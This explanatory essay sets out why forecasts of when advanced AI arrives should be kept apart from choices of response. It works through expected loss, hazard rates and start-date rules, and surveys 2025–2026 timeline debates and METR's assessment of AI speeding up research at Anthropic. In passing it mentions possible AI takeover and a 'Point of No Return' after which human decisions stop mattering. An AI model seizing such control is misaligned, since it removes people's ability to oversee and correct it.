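# Separating forecasts of when a risk arrives from choices of response under uncertainty

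## The two questions and why analysts keep them apart

In decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, analysts usually divide the problem of a future danger into two questions: when may it arrive, and what should people do about it? The first question calls for a forecast, which later events can confirm or refute. Choosing a response depends on that forecast, but also on how well each option would work, what its drawbacks are and how bad the harm would be. Earthquakes, pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) all raise both questions. Experts' dates for advanced AI differ by decades, but governments and companies must decide now whether to prepare, regulate, slow down or carry on.

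People who disagree about when a risk will arrive can still agree on how to respond. In 2025, two groups with very different views of AI's future wrote a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and soon far surpass human ability. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The joint essay defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as systems that can do virtually everything humans do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan did not expect it any time soon, and thought that people would outperform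 the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.

Yet both groups backed the same policies, which they called "sensible in any possible future world". They wanted independent audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise inside government. They also agreed that current AIs should have no autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that governments should watch for a company secretly automating its own research. Events have already put in doubt one of their shared forecasts, that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the case for audits does not depend on it. By December 2026, AI had written a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing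 Too Fast*, described it as a seeming demonstration that AI can make scientific discoveries on its own.

People who agree on a date may still disagree about how to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that AGI by 2027 was plausible and that the United States had to win the race to build it, a position that an article in Lawfare criticises. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also considered 2027 plausible, and Kokotajlo's median when *AI 2027* came out was 2028, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), they called for an international deal among the major powers and a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Larsen wanted development to take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. The dates match only loosely, because in 2025 Kokotajlo and his co-authors had moved their medians to later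 dates. But a difference of a year or two can hardly explain why Aschenbrenner wants to race and they want to slow down.

A newer case also pairs similar timelines with different responses, though without exact years. Semafor reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thought in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away. On November 30 Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, also writes of superintelligence as something to plan for now. Hours after Amodei's call, he proposed a different kind of limit, a cap on how smart such systems may become relative to people. The cap would rise as confidence in safety measures grows.

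Some disputes about how to respond to a risk have little to do with when it will arrive. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have a reason to make their models safe because people will not use agents that disobey them. Jensen Huang of Nvidia held that companies should pause if they find their products unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can". In *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the dispute is about what markets and companies will do unprompted, and a better forecast of the date would not settle it.

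### Arrival dates and hazard rates

The arrival date is the uncertain time at which a defined dangerous event or capability occurs. A timing forecast is a probability distribution over that date rather than a single year. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 meant that strong AGI had a 50% chance of existing by then and a 50% chance of arriving later or never. A response is anything people do about the risk, including carrying on as before.

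Forecasters can express the same distribution as a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability that the event happens within the period is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of arrival within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the event has not already happened. If the same rate continued, the probability of arrival would pass one half shortly before the end of the sixth year, so a monthly risk that sounds negligible can imply a median arrival date less than six years away.

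### The decision problem

Analysts usually set out a choice under uncertainty as a table. Each row is an act the decision maker could take, each column is a state the world might turn out to be in, and each cell holds the outcome of that act in that state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk. The walk is very comfortable without an umbrella if the day stays dry, miserable without one if it rains, and comfortable with one in either case. To choose, the walker needs a probability for each state and a number for how good or bad each outcome is.

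For a danger with an uncertain date, the states are the possible arrival dates and the numbers are losses. The expected loss from an act a is

expected loss(a) = C(a) + Σ P(t) × L(a, t)

where the sum runs over all possible arrival dates t, including "never". P(t) is the probability that the forecast gives to date t. L(a, t) is the loss if the event arrives at t and the decision maker has chosen a. C(a) is the cost of the act itself, which the decision maker pays whether or not the event ever comes. The best act is the one with the smallest total.

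Some invented numbers, in arbitrary units of loss, make this concrete:

| Act | Arrival within 3 years | Arrival in 3 to 10 years | Later or never | Cost of the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 100 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Prepare | 70 | 20 | 10 | 5 |

Someone who gives the three periods probabilities of 20, 40 and 40 percent faces an expected loss of 52 from carrying on and 31 from preparing, of which 26 comes from the danger and 5 from the act of preparing. Someone who expects a much later arrival, with probabilities of 5, 15 and 80 percent, faces an expected loss of 30 from carrying on and 19.5 from preparing. Both should prepare, much as Kokotajlo and Narayanan can both favour audits. But if the act of preparing added a loss of 30 instead of 5, preparing would bring an expected loss of 56 under the first forecast, compared with 52 for carrying on, so a person who accepts every probability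 in that forecast should carry on.

Only P(t) belongs to the timing forecast. The losses and costs belong to the choice of response, but they depend partly on facts. L(a, t), for example, includes a prediction of how much good the act would do, which can be right or wrong. Whether China and the United States would keep to an agreed slowdown is a factual question, and so is whether Zuckerberg is right about what customers will tolerate. Separating the date from the response therefore does not separate facts from values. Two people who agree on the date but disagree on the policy may have different values, or they may expect the policy to have different effects.

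### What licenses the split

The theory behind the formula comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Savage proposed axioms that a person's preferences among acts should satisfy. He proved that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the utility of the act's outcome in that state. The expected-loss formula reverses the sign, so that smaller is better, and lists the act's own cost separately. Savage also proved that such a person's preferences determine exactly one probability function, and determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale.

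That result supports the split because, in it, people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes. This arrangement serves to "neatly separate desire and belief" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and two of the axioms preserve the separation.

Under one of these axioms, the size of a prize must not affect which event a person would rather bet on. Someone who would rather win $10 if strong AGI arrives by 2030 than if a coin lands heads should make the same choice when the prize is $10,000. Applied to forecasts, the axiom rules out the common temptation to call an event more probable because it would be terrible. How bad the event would be is already counted in the loss.

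The other axiom is that the ranking of two outcomes must not depend on which state produced them. This fails if outcomes are described incompletely, since lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The outcome therefore has to be described fully, as "lemonade in hot weather". Likewise, the loss in the formula depends on the date t as well as the act, because a year of delayed medical progress may matter more or less depending on how soon the danger comes.

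Keeping belief apart from desire is not enough. Another reference entry, *Decision Theory*, lists four conditions for a well-formed decision problem. Three concern value, such as the requirement that acts and states matter only for the consequences they produce. The fourth is that the decision maker does not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. The philosopher Johanna Thoma likewise describes states as conditions "out of my control", using the example of a person deciding whether to live on a boat that may not be seaworthy. In the formula, P(t) must therefore be the same in every row of the table.

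Weather satisfies the condition about as well as anything does, because carrying an umbrella does not change the chance of rain. A forecast is useful even to people who cannot change the weather and don't know what causes it. The forecaster can publish one figure, say a 30 percent chance of rain, without asking who will read it. A commuter in a good suit who would lose 10 by getting wet and 1 by carrying an umbrella compares an expected loss of 3 with a certain loss of 1, and takes the umbrella. A swimmer on the way to the beach who would lose only 2 by getting wet compares 0.6 with 1, and goes without one. They act differently, but both can use the same forecast.

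A smoker deciding whether to quit breaks the condition if she treats her remaining lifespan as the uncertain state, because smoking shortens lives and her choice therefore changes the probabilities. Under Savage's framework, she must redraw the table with states she cannot affect, such as how her body tends to react to smoke.

For AI, the dispute is over whether the arrival date is independent of the response. Few people object in principle to keeping beliefs about dates apart from wishes about them, but some responses can change the date. Training more auditors probably leaves it about where it was, but a slowdown is meant to delay it, and even a published forecast may change what developers do. An analyst who uses one fixed P(t) to judge a slowdown leaves out the main benefit its supporters expect.

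### Risk assessment and risk management

Public agencies have a further reason to keep the questions apart. Officials who want a particular rule may be tempted to shade their estimate of the danger to support it, and opponents may do the reverse. In the United States the classic treatment is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which regulators call the Red Book and which deals mainly with chemicals and other hazards to public health. It defines risk assessment as the use of scientific evidence to estimate harm. Assessors ask whether a substance causes harm, how the harm varies with the dose and how much of the substance people encounter, then combine the answers into an overall estimate. Risk management is the choice among possible rules, which can legitimately take economic, social and political concerns into account.

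The National Research Council committee wanted a clear conceptual distinction between assessing risks and managing them, but advised against moving the assessors into a separate organisation, because assessors and managers need to talk to each other. It also recognised that the two activities overlap. When the science can't settle a question, such as how to infer the effects of low doses in people from those of high doses in animals, an assessor has to pick an assumption, and some assumptions are more cautious than others. The committee recommended writing guidelines for such choices in advance, so that nobody could pick the assumption to suit the case. Forecasters of AI face a similar choice when they decide what counts as "strong AGI", a term whose varying use has caused substantial confusion, according to a piece in Asterisk.

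In the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), a successor committee kept the conceptual distinction and set it inside a broader framework for making decisions. The committee complained that assessment had drifted too far from the choices it was supposed to inform. Levy (2009), in *An Overview of "Science and Decisions"*, explained that the committee saw risk assessment as a method for comparing options for managing a risk, "not as an end in itself". On this view, decision-makers should say early on which options they are considering, and assessors should then estimate what bears on those options. The same criticism applies to AI timing, since a careful median year for strong AGI is of little use to an official whose decision depends on when AI systems will be able to break into power grids.

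Some AI forecasters keep the two questions apart in their own publications. On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo described *AI 2027* as a scenario forecast. He and his coauthors had added a footnote saying that they were not recommending the future they depicted and hoped it would not happen. The host introduced their next report, *AI 2040*, as one "with a different goal".

The most official example is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write to inform governments. The second edition came out in 2026. It aims to synthesise the scientific evidence and makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry's page on the *International AI safety report 2026*; Australia had a representative on the expert advisory panel. The experts also review what researchers know about safeguards and how well they work. This is consistent with making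 no recommendations, since the effect of a response is as much a factual matter as the size of the danger. The experts leave governments to weigh the options. The 2009 committee's complaint still partly applies, because experts who write for many governments at once cannot build their assessment around the options that any one of them is considering.

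## What a timing forecast must tell a decision maker

Forecasters often do not know what options their readers are weighing, so they have to decide how much detail to give. The simplest forecast is a single date. A full probability distribution gives more information, and a hazard rate shows how the danger changes as time passes without the event. The most demanding forecast gives a separate distribution for each policy under consideration. More detail takes more work, and some decisions don't need it.

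### When one date is enough

For one class of problems a single number is all a planner needs. Suppose the planner must choose a date a by which to be ready, the event arrives at an uncertain date T, and the loss is the square of the gap between them. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

E[(a − T)²] = (a − E[T])² + Var(T)

The planner's choice of a does not affect the variance, Var(T), which measures how uncertain the arrival date is. The other part is zero when a equals the mean date, E[T]. The planner should therefore act as if the event were certain to arrive on that date, whether the uncertainty spans a month or thirty years. Economists call this certainty equivalence.

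Herbert Simon proved in 1956 that the property extends to plans covering many periods, and Henri Theil generalised the result in 1957 to planners who control several things at once. The loss must be quadratic, as above, and the dynamics must be linear, which means that next period's situation is a weighted sum of the present situation and the planner's action, plus a random disturbance that the planner cannot influence. Under these conditions, the planner can replace every future disturbance with its expected value, solve the problem as though nothing were uncertain, and carry out the first step. When the next period begins, the planner updates the expected values and solves again.

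Squared loss penalizes being a year too early as much as being a year too late, but the two errors are seldom equally harmful when preparing for a danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the event is equally likely to arrive in 2 years or 12, so the mean is 7. Each year of being ready too early adds 1 to the loss, because someone has to maintain the safeguards, and each year of being late adds 10.

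| Ready in | Loss if arrival is in year 2 | Loss if arrival is in year 12 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Year 7 | 50 | 5 | 27.5 |
| Year 12 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

A planner who knew only the mean would aim for year 7, when the event cannot happen, and would face more than five times the expected loss of being ready in year 2.

The median can be a worse target than the mean. If the early date has a probability of 45 percent and the late date 55 percent, the median is 12 years, and aiming for it gives an expected loss of 45, compared with 5.5 for being ready in year 2. If ten points of probability move from the late date to the early one, the median drops from 12 years to 2, although the best plan stays the same. The mean also has a problem for AI, because the mean arrival date is infinite if there is any chance that the event never happens.

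### Broad distributions and hazard rates

Public debate about AI still focuses on single years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed experts disagree, and anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that the experts outside its range see less clearly. Many of those experts have broad distributions themselves. Before he shortened his forecast in November 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

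Ord points out that if Kokotajlo summed up his distribution as "4 years", almost everyone would hear "between 3 and 5 years". A policy maker who understood the whole distribution would instead conclude that nobody knows the date, which could be next year or six presidential terms away, with a one in five chance of falling outside even that range. Some disagreements about timelines disappear once people describe whole distributions. If one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that ten or twenty years is more likely, both are right on Ord's own distribution. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years.

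Readers also come to associate forecasters with the year they name. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* to prevent misunderstandings, explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Disagreement among experts supports a broad distribution only to the extent that they are forecasting the same event from comparable evidence. Ord acknowledges that they often use terms such as AGI differently. A forecast that spans a century is also less useful because it rules out very little. A forecaster with good new evidence should narrow it.

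Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for everything later. Officials who take office in 2033 will know whether such an AI exists. If it does not, the chance that it arrives in their term is higher than 13 percent, because only 37 points of the distribution remain and 13 out of 37 is 35 percent. For officials taking office in 2029, the same calculation gives 35 out of 72, or 49 percent.

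These conditional chances are a hazard rate, measured per term of office instead of per month. Anyone with the full distribution can calculate it, so it adds no information, but it is the figure that someone in office needs. It accounts only for the event not having happened yet, and by 2033 forecasters will have learned much more than that.

### Which event is arriving

A timing forecast is of little help if it predicts the wrong event, even if it describes the uncertainty perfectly. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts two milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) as AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually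 all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work.

Different people need these two dates. A security agency that fears the theft of an automated researcher needs the date for SAR. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal at least the recipe for training one. A labour ministry needs the date for TED-AI, or for something later, such as when employers have reorganised their work. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) accepts that AI could start to improve itself, but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, the ministry would learn little about unemployment from even a perfect forecast of TED-AI.

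Small changes in a definition matter more as the event gets closer. When a median forecast is only a few years away, a different definition can easily double or triple the time remaining, according to *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, defines "adequacy" as the point at which AIs could make any progress at all on AI research without humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow research more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed it up. In April 2026 Cotra thought that adequacy was very close and that parity might take another couple of years. Two people who agree about what AI can do could therefore give dates years apart because they are forecasting different milestones.

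Cotra also thinks that many policy arguments are really about how soon after its arrival AGI will change the physical world. People who worry little about extinction now often expect AGI soon, but they expect that change to be slow. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) uses the example of an AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by 2028. Some people expect centuries' worth of new technology within months of that date, while others expect research to speed up modestly or just keep its old pace. The first group has good reason to want a slowdown, since even a year or two would give society time to absorb one wave of inventions before the next. People who expect modest change see little to gain from a slowdown. Both groups could agree on the 2028 date without learning why they disagree about policy.

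This explains a lot, but not the disagreement between Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who both expected AI to advance explosively once it could automate AI research.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between the time until AI takes over AI research, the time until a visible AI takeover, and the time until a "Point of No Return", after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. The Point of No Return matters most to anyone asking how long they can wait, but it is hard to forecast and may be hard to recognise even afterwards. SAR has the practical advantage that people can look for signs of it inside companies.

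### Forecasts in late 2026

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 and published their findings in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

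The uncertainty around "twice" is wide. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports the conclusions.

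In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speedup in researchers' labour. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If those matter about equally, the speedup in algorithms is only the square root of the speedup in labour, so labour must go four to nine times as fast. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, Cotra raises the present figure to about ten. Anthropic's staff had reported about twelve in informal polls.

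In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario. By April, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The AI Futures Project's timelines shortened only slightly in August, when Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave SAR a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. METR's figures then implied that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August distribution had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speedup that large by November.

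On November 10 the whole group forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date SAR:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AIs' research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
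| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup that each point on the capability index brings | July or December 2027 |
| Apply Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that better software alone can sustain runaway progress | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match a 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 (median) |

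The dates cluster, but the methods are not independent. Several use the same company's data or its staff's impressions, and if those are misleading, the dates based on them will all be wrong. The February date comes from a model whose predictions had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. METR had ruled out training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that it had not ruled out compute for experiments, which any sensible company would expand as its researchers became more productive. He also finds the reported speedups in labour implausible. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than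 its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median respondent would give up 40 percent of their colleagues rather than go back from the newest AI to an older model, which implies a speedup of only about 1.3. This probably understates the total effect, because the comparison was not with having no AI.

Tadepalli's other objection is about the step from SAR to TED-AI. People with long timelines usually argue that this step will be slow because AI companies lack data from other fields. METR's evidence from Anthropic is about the automation of AI research and doesn't address that argument. The objection weakens the TED-AI forecast much more than the SAR forecast.

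Narayanan doubts the earlier step from automated tasks to faster progress. He observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet they release products only moderately faster because people still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. His example is evidence against extrapolating Anthropic's automation figures to 100 percent. It is weaker evidence against METR's main estimate, which measures how good the models have become rather than how many tasks AI performs.

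Other forecasters accept the evidence of acceleration but assign different probabilities to the dates. Mowshowitz puts SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Past errors give some reason not to dismiss the early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress than occurred. The main exception was the leaders of AI companies, who were only a little too optimistic.

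Much of the remaining spread comes from the choice of model. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's approach and separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, which researchers can test quickly. The second is knowing whether a good score reflects anything valuable in the real world, which is much harder to check. If AI improves as fast at the second as at the first, the model forecasts TED-AI in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the forecast moves twenty months later, to February 2029. There is little direct evidence about this relative rate.

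### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if neither companies nor governments slow development down. Their date does not account for the chance of a slowdown, or for when SAR would arrive if one happened.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 is 60 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 45 percent. A school system that has no say over AI policy should plan on 45 percent. A government deciding whether to impose a slowdown needs the 60 and 10 percent figures separately, because the difference between them is part of the benefit of a slowdown. If officials mistake the 60 percent for the overall forecast, they will overstate the danger.

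The forecasters want policy makers to avoid the scenario their date assumes. In the same post, they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Three weeks later, Lifland (2026) wrote in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Their conditional date supports the case for urgency, but a government would also need a forecast of what the slowdown would achieve.

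"Substantial" needs a threshold as well. Without one, if SAR has not arrived by 2028 and companies have taken a few short pauses, people will argue over whether the forecast was wrong or its condition was not met.

### Whether forecasters can leave the values to others

The discussion so far suggests a simple division of labour in which forecasters supply probabilities and decision makers supply values. Philosophers of science argued over a similar division in the 1950s. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that scientists accept and reject hypotheses without ever being certain of them, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles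 is free of defects. Rudner concluded that making value judgements is part of a scientist's job.

Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state how probable a hypothesis is on the evidence and let other people act on that. A single verdict of "safe" would not suit all of those people, because they face different stakes. For example, someone should be surer that a batch of polio vaccine is safe before giving it to children than before giving it to animals.

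Anthropic's reporting shows the advantage of Jeffrey's approach. Under the company's safety policy, progress at twice the earlier rate is a threshold if AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR, which read the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts METR's suggestion that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, because the company had privately thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But readers who would have acted at a factor of 1.8 could not tell from the statement that they should. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed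 that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal to report probabilities. He argued that a scientist who assigns a hypothesis a probability of 60 percent has accepted another hypothesis, that 60 percent is the right figure. Jeffrey answered that being 60 percent confident of something is not the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. That seems right about an individual's confidence, but a published forecast is different because it usually comes from a model that somebody has to choose.

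Forecasters can partly address this difficulty by giving each model a probability and averaging the results. They must still decide which models to include and when to stop looking for errors, and the right time to stop depends on how much harm delay and error would do. Lifland and colleagues published quickly "given the urgency of the topic", while admitting that their modelling might contain mistakes. That was a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, and a reasonable one if SAR is a year away.

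Choosing the event involves values even more plainly. A group that forecasts the automation of AI research rather than the loss of clerical jobs has decided which harm most deserves attention, and it cannot make that decision from probabilities alone. Jeffrey's rule still applies once the event and the model are fixed, so the forecaster should not give an earlier date because the event would be terrible. Where the choice of model matters, forecasters can publish a date for each serious candidate, as ronbodkin did with June 2027 and February 2029, so that readers who distrust one assumption can use the other date.

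## Turning an arrival forecast into a start date

To choose when to start work, decision makers need to know the distribution of arrival dates, what protection costs, how much loss it would prevent and how long it takes to set up. Suppose for now that the hazard is exogenous, meaning that the decision makers' actions do not change it. For example, a town that builds a tsunami wall does not affect earthquakes. Suppose also that the town learns nothing by waiting, since the prospect of learning can itself be a reason to delay.

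### The price of a short delay

Let K be the cost of the wall, which the town pays once, when it starts building. Let L be the loss that the wall prevents if the wave comes after the wall is up. If the wall would prevent 60 percent of damage worth 100, L is 60. Let r be the discount rate. At 5 percent a year, a cost of 100 due next year counts about the same as a cost of 95 today, so the town gains by putting off a payment. Assume for now that the town can build the wall instantly.

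Now compare starting today with starting a month from now. If the wave comes during that month, the town suffers L but never pays K, so the delay has left it worse off by L − K. The chance of this, per unit of time, is the hazard rate h. Against that, the town keeps its money for a month longer, which is worth r × K per unit of time. Starting today is better when

h × (L − K) > r × K

With K at 10, L at 100 and r at 5 percent, waiting saves 0.5 a year, so the hazard rate has to exceed 0.5/90, or about 0.56 percent a year, to justify starting now. If the hazard stayed constant at that level, the median arrival date would be about 125 years away.

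### Protection that takes years to build

Few protections against AI work instantly. A company that wants to stop a foreign state from stealing its models may have to redesign its data centres and vet its staff, which takes years. This is the lead time, d. Starting slightly later postpones the day the protection begins to work, and does harm only if the event it guards against arrives between the old day and the new one.

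The chance per year of arrival at around that time is the probability density d years ahead, f(d). It differs from the hazard rate because it is the chance as seen from today, when the event might still come earlier. The loss lies d years in the future, so it counts for e^(−rd) × L. Delay still saves interest on K. It also saves the whole of K if the event arrives during the delay itself, because nobody would then start. Starting now is better when

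e^(−rd) × f(d) × L > (r + h) × K

where h is today's hazard rate. If d is zero, f(d) equals h and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

With the same costs, a constant hazard of 5 percent a year and a lead time of three years, the density three years ahead is 0.05 × e^(−0.15), or about 4.3 percent a year. Discounting this and multiplying by 100 gives about 3.7 on the left side. The right side is (0.05 + 0.05) × 10 = 1.0. Each year of waiting costs 3.7 and saves 1.0, so the company should start now, even though the event has a 14 percent chance of arriving before the protection is ready.

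Other constant hazards give different answers:

| Hazard rate per year | Median arrival | Cost of waiting, per year | Saving from waiting, per year | Start now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 139 years | 0.42 | 0.55 | No |
| 5% | 14 years | 3.7 | 1.0 | Yes |
| 20% | 3.5 years | 9.4 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 100% | 8 months | 4.3 | 10.5 | No |

The last row is a "no" for the opposite reason from the first. A protection that takes three years will almost certainly be too late if the median arrival is eight months away, so the money should go to something quicker and perhaps cruder. As the forecast arrival moves closer, the case for a slow protection can therefore strengthen for a while and then disappear.

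These comparisons only set "now" against "slightly later". They settle the matter if the answer does not reverse at some later date. To check, a planner can work out the expected net benefit of starting at every possible time s:

V(s) = L × ∫ e^(−rt) f(t) dt − K × e^(−rs) × S(s)

The integral runs from s + d onwards, and S(s) is the probability that the event has not arrived by time s. With a constant hazard of 5 percent, an earlier start is always worth more. Starting now is worth 27.0, starting in a year 24.5 and starting in five years 16.4.

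A lull in the hazard can make the short comparison give the wrong answer. Suppose that protection is instant and costs the same as before, but that the hazard is 1 percent a year for the next six months, zero for the following 20 years and 5 percent a year after that. The short comparison favours starting now, because 0.01 × 90 is more than 0.5. But waiting until the lull ends is better, because it gives up protection worth about 0.5 and cuts the present value of the cost from 10 to about 3.6. Someone who expected other people to halt AI development soon and for a long time would have roughly this kind of forecast. When the short comparison favours waiting, starting now cannot be the best plan, but the planner still has to work out how long to wait.

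### Being early and being late

The start-now rules suit a single loss that happens on one day. When harm builds up for as long as people are unprepared, the planner wants a target date for being ready. For example, a labour ministry without a retraining scheme does more harm in its third year of delay than in its first month.

Suppose that each year of being ready too early costs E and each year of being late costs U. Moving the target date a little later saves E for every unit of time if the event has not arrived by the target, and costs U if it has. These balance when (1 − F) × E = F × U, where F is the probability that the event has arrived by the target date. Rearranging gives

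F = E / (E + U)

If being late is nine times as bad as being early, F is 1/10. The ministry should aim to be ready by the 10th percentile of the forecast, the date by which the event has a one in ten chance of arriving. The median is the right target only when the two errors are equally bad.

This also explains why, in the earlier example of an event due in year 2 or year 12, the best plan did not change when the median jumped by ten years. Being late was ten times as bad as being early, so the rule gives F = 1/11, or about 9 percent. The probability of year 2 was well above that, whether it was 45 or 55 percent.

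To get a start date, the planner subtracts the lead time from the target date. With a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, the 10th percentile of the arrival time is 2.1 years away and the median is 13.9. If preparation takes three years, a planner who aims for the 10th percentile should have started about eleven months ago, while one who aims for the median would not need to start for almost eleven years.

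People whose medians differ a lot may have similar 10th percentiles. Ord's median was eight years later than Kokotajlo's, but their 10th percentiles, the lower ends of their 80 percent intervals, were only about two years apart, at 2027 and about 2029. A preparation that takes three years was already urgent under both forecasts.

The rule becomes harder to use as the stakes rise. If being late is 999 times as bad as being early, the target is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches one in a thousand. Forecasters who disagree by years about the median have very little evidence about that date. In practice, such a ratio means preparing as fast as possible, and the disagreement is then about whether the ratio is right.

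### A start rule from cryptography

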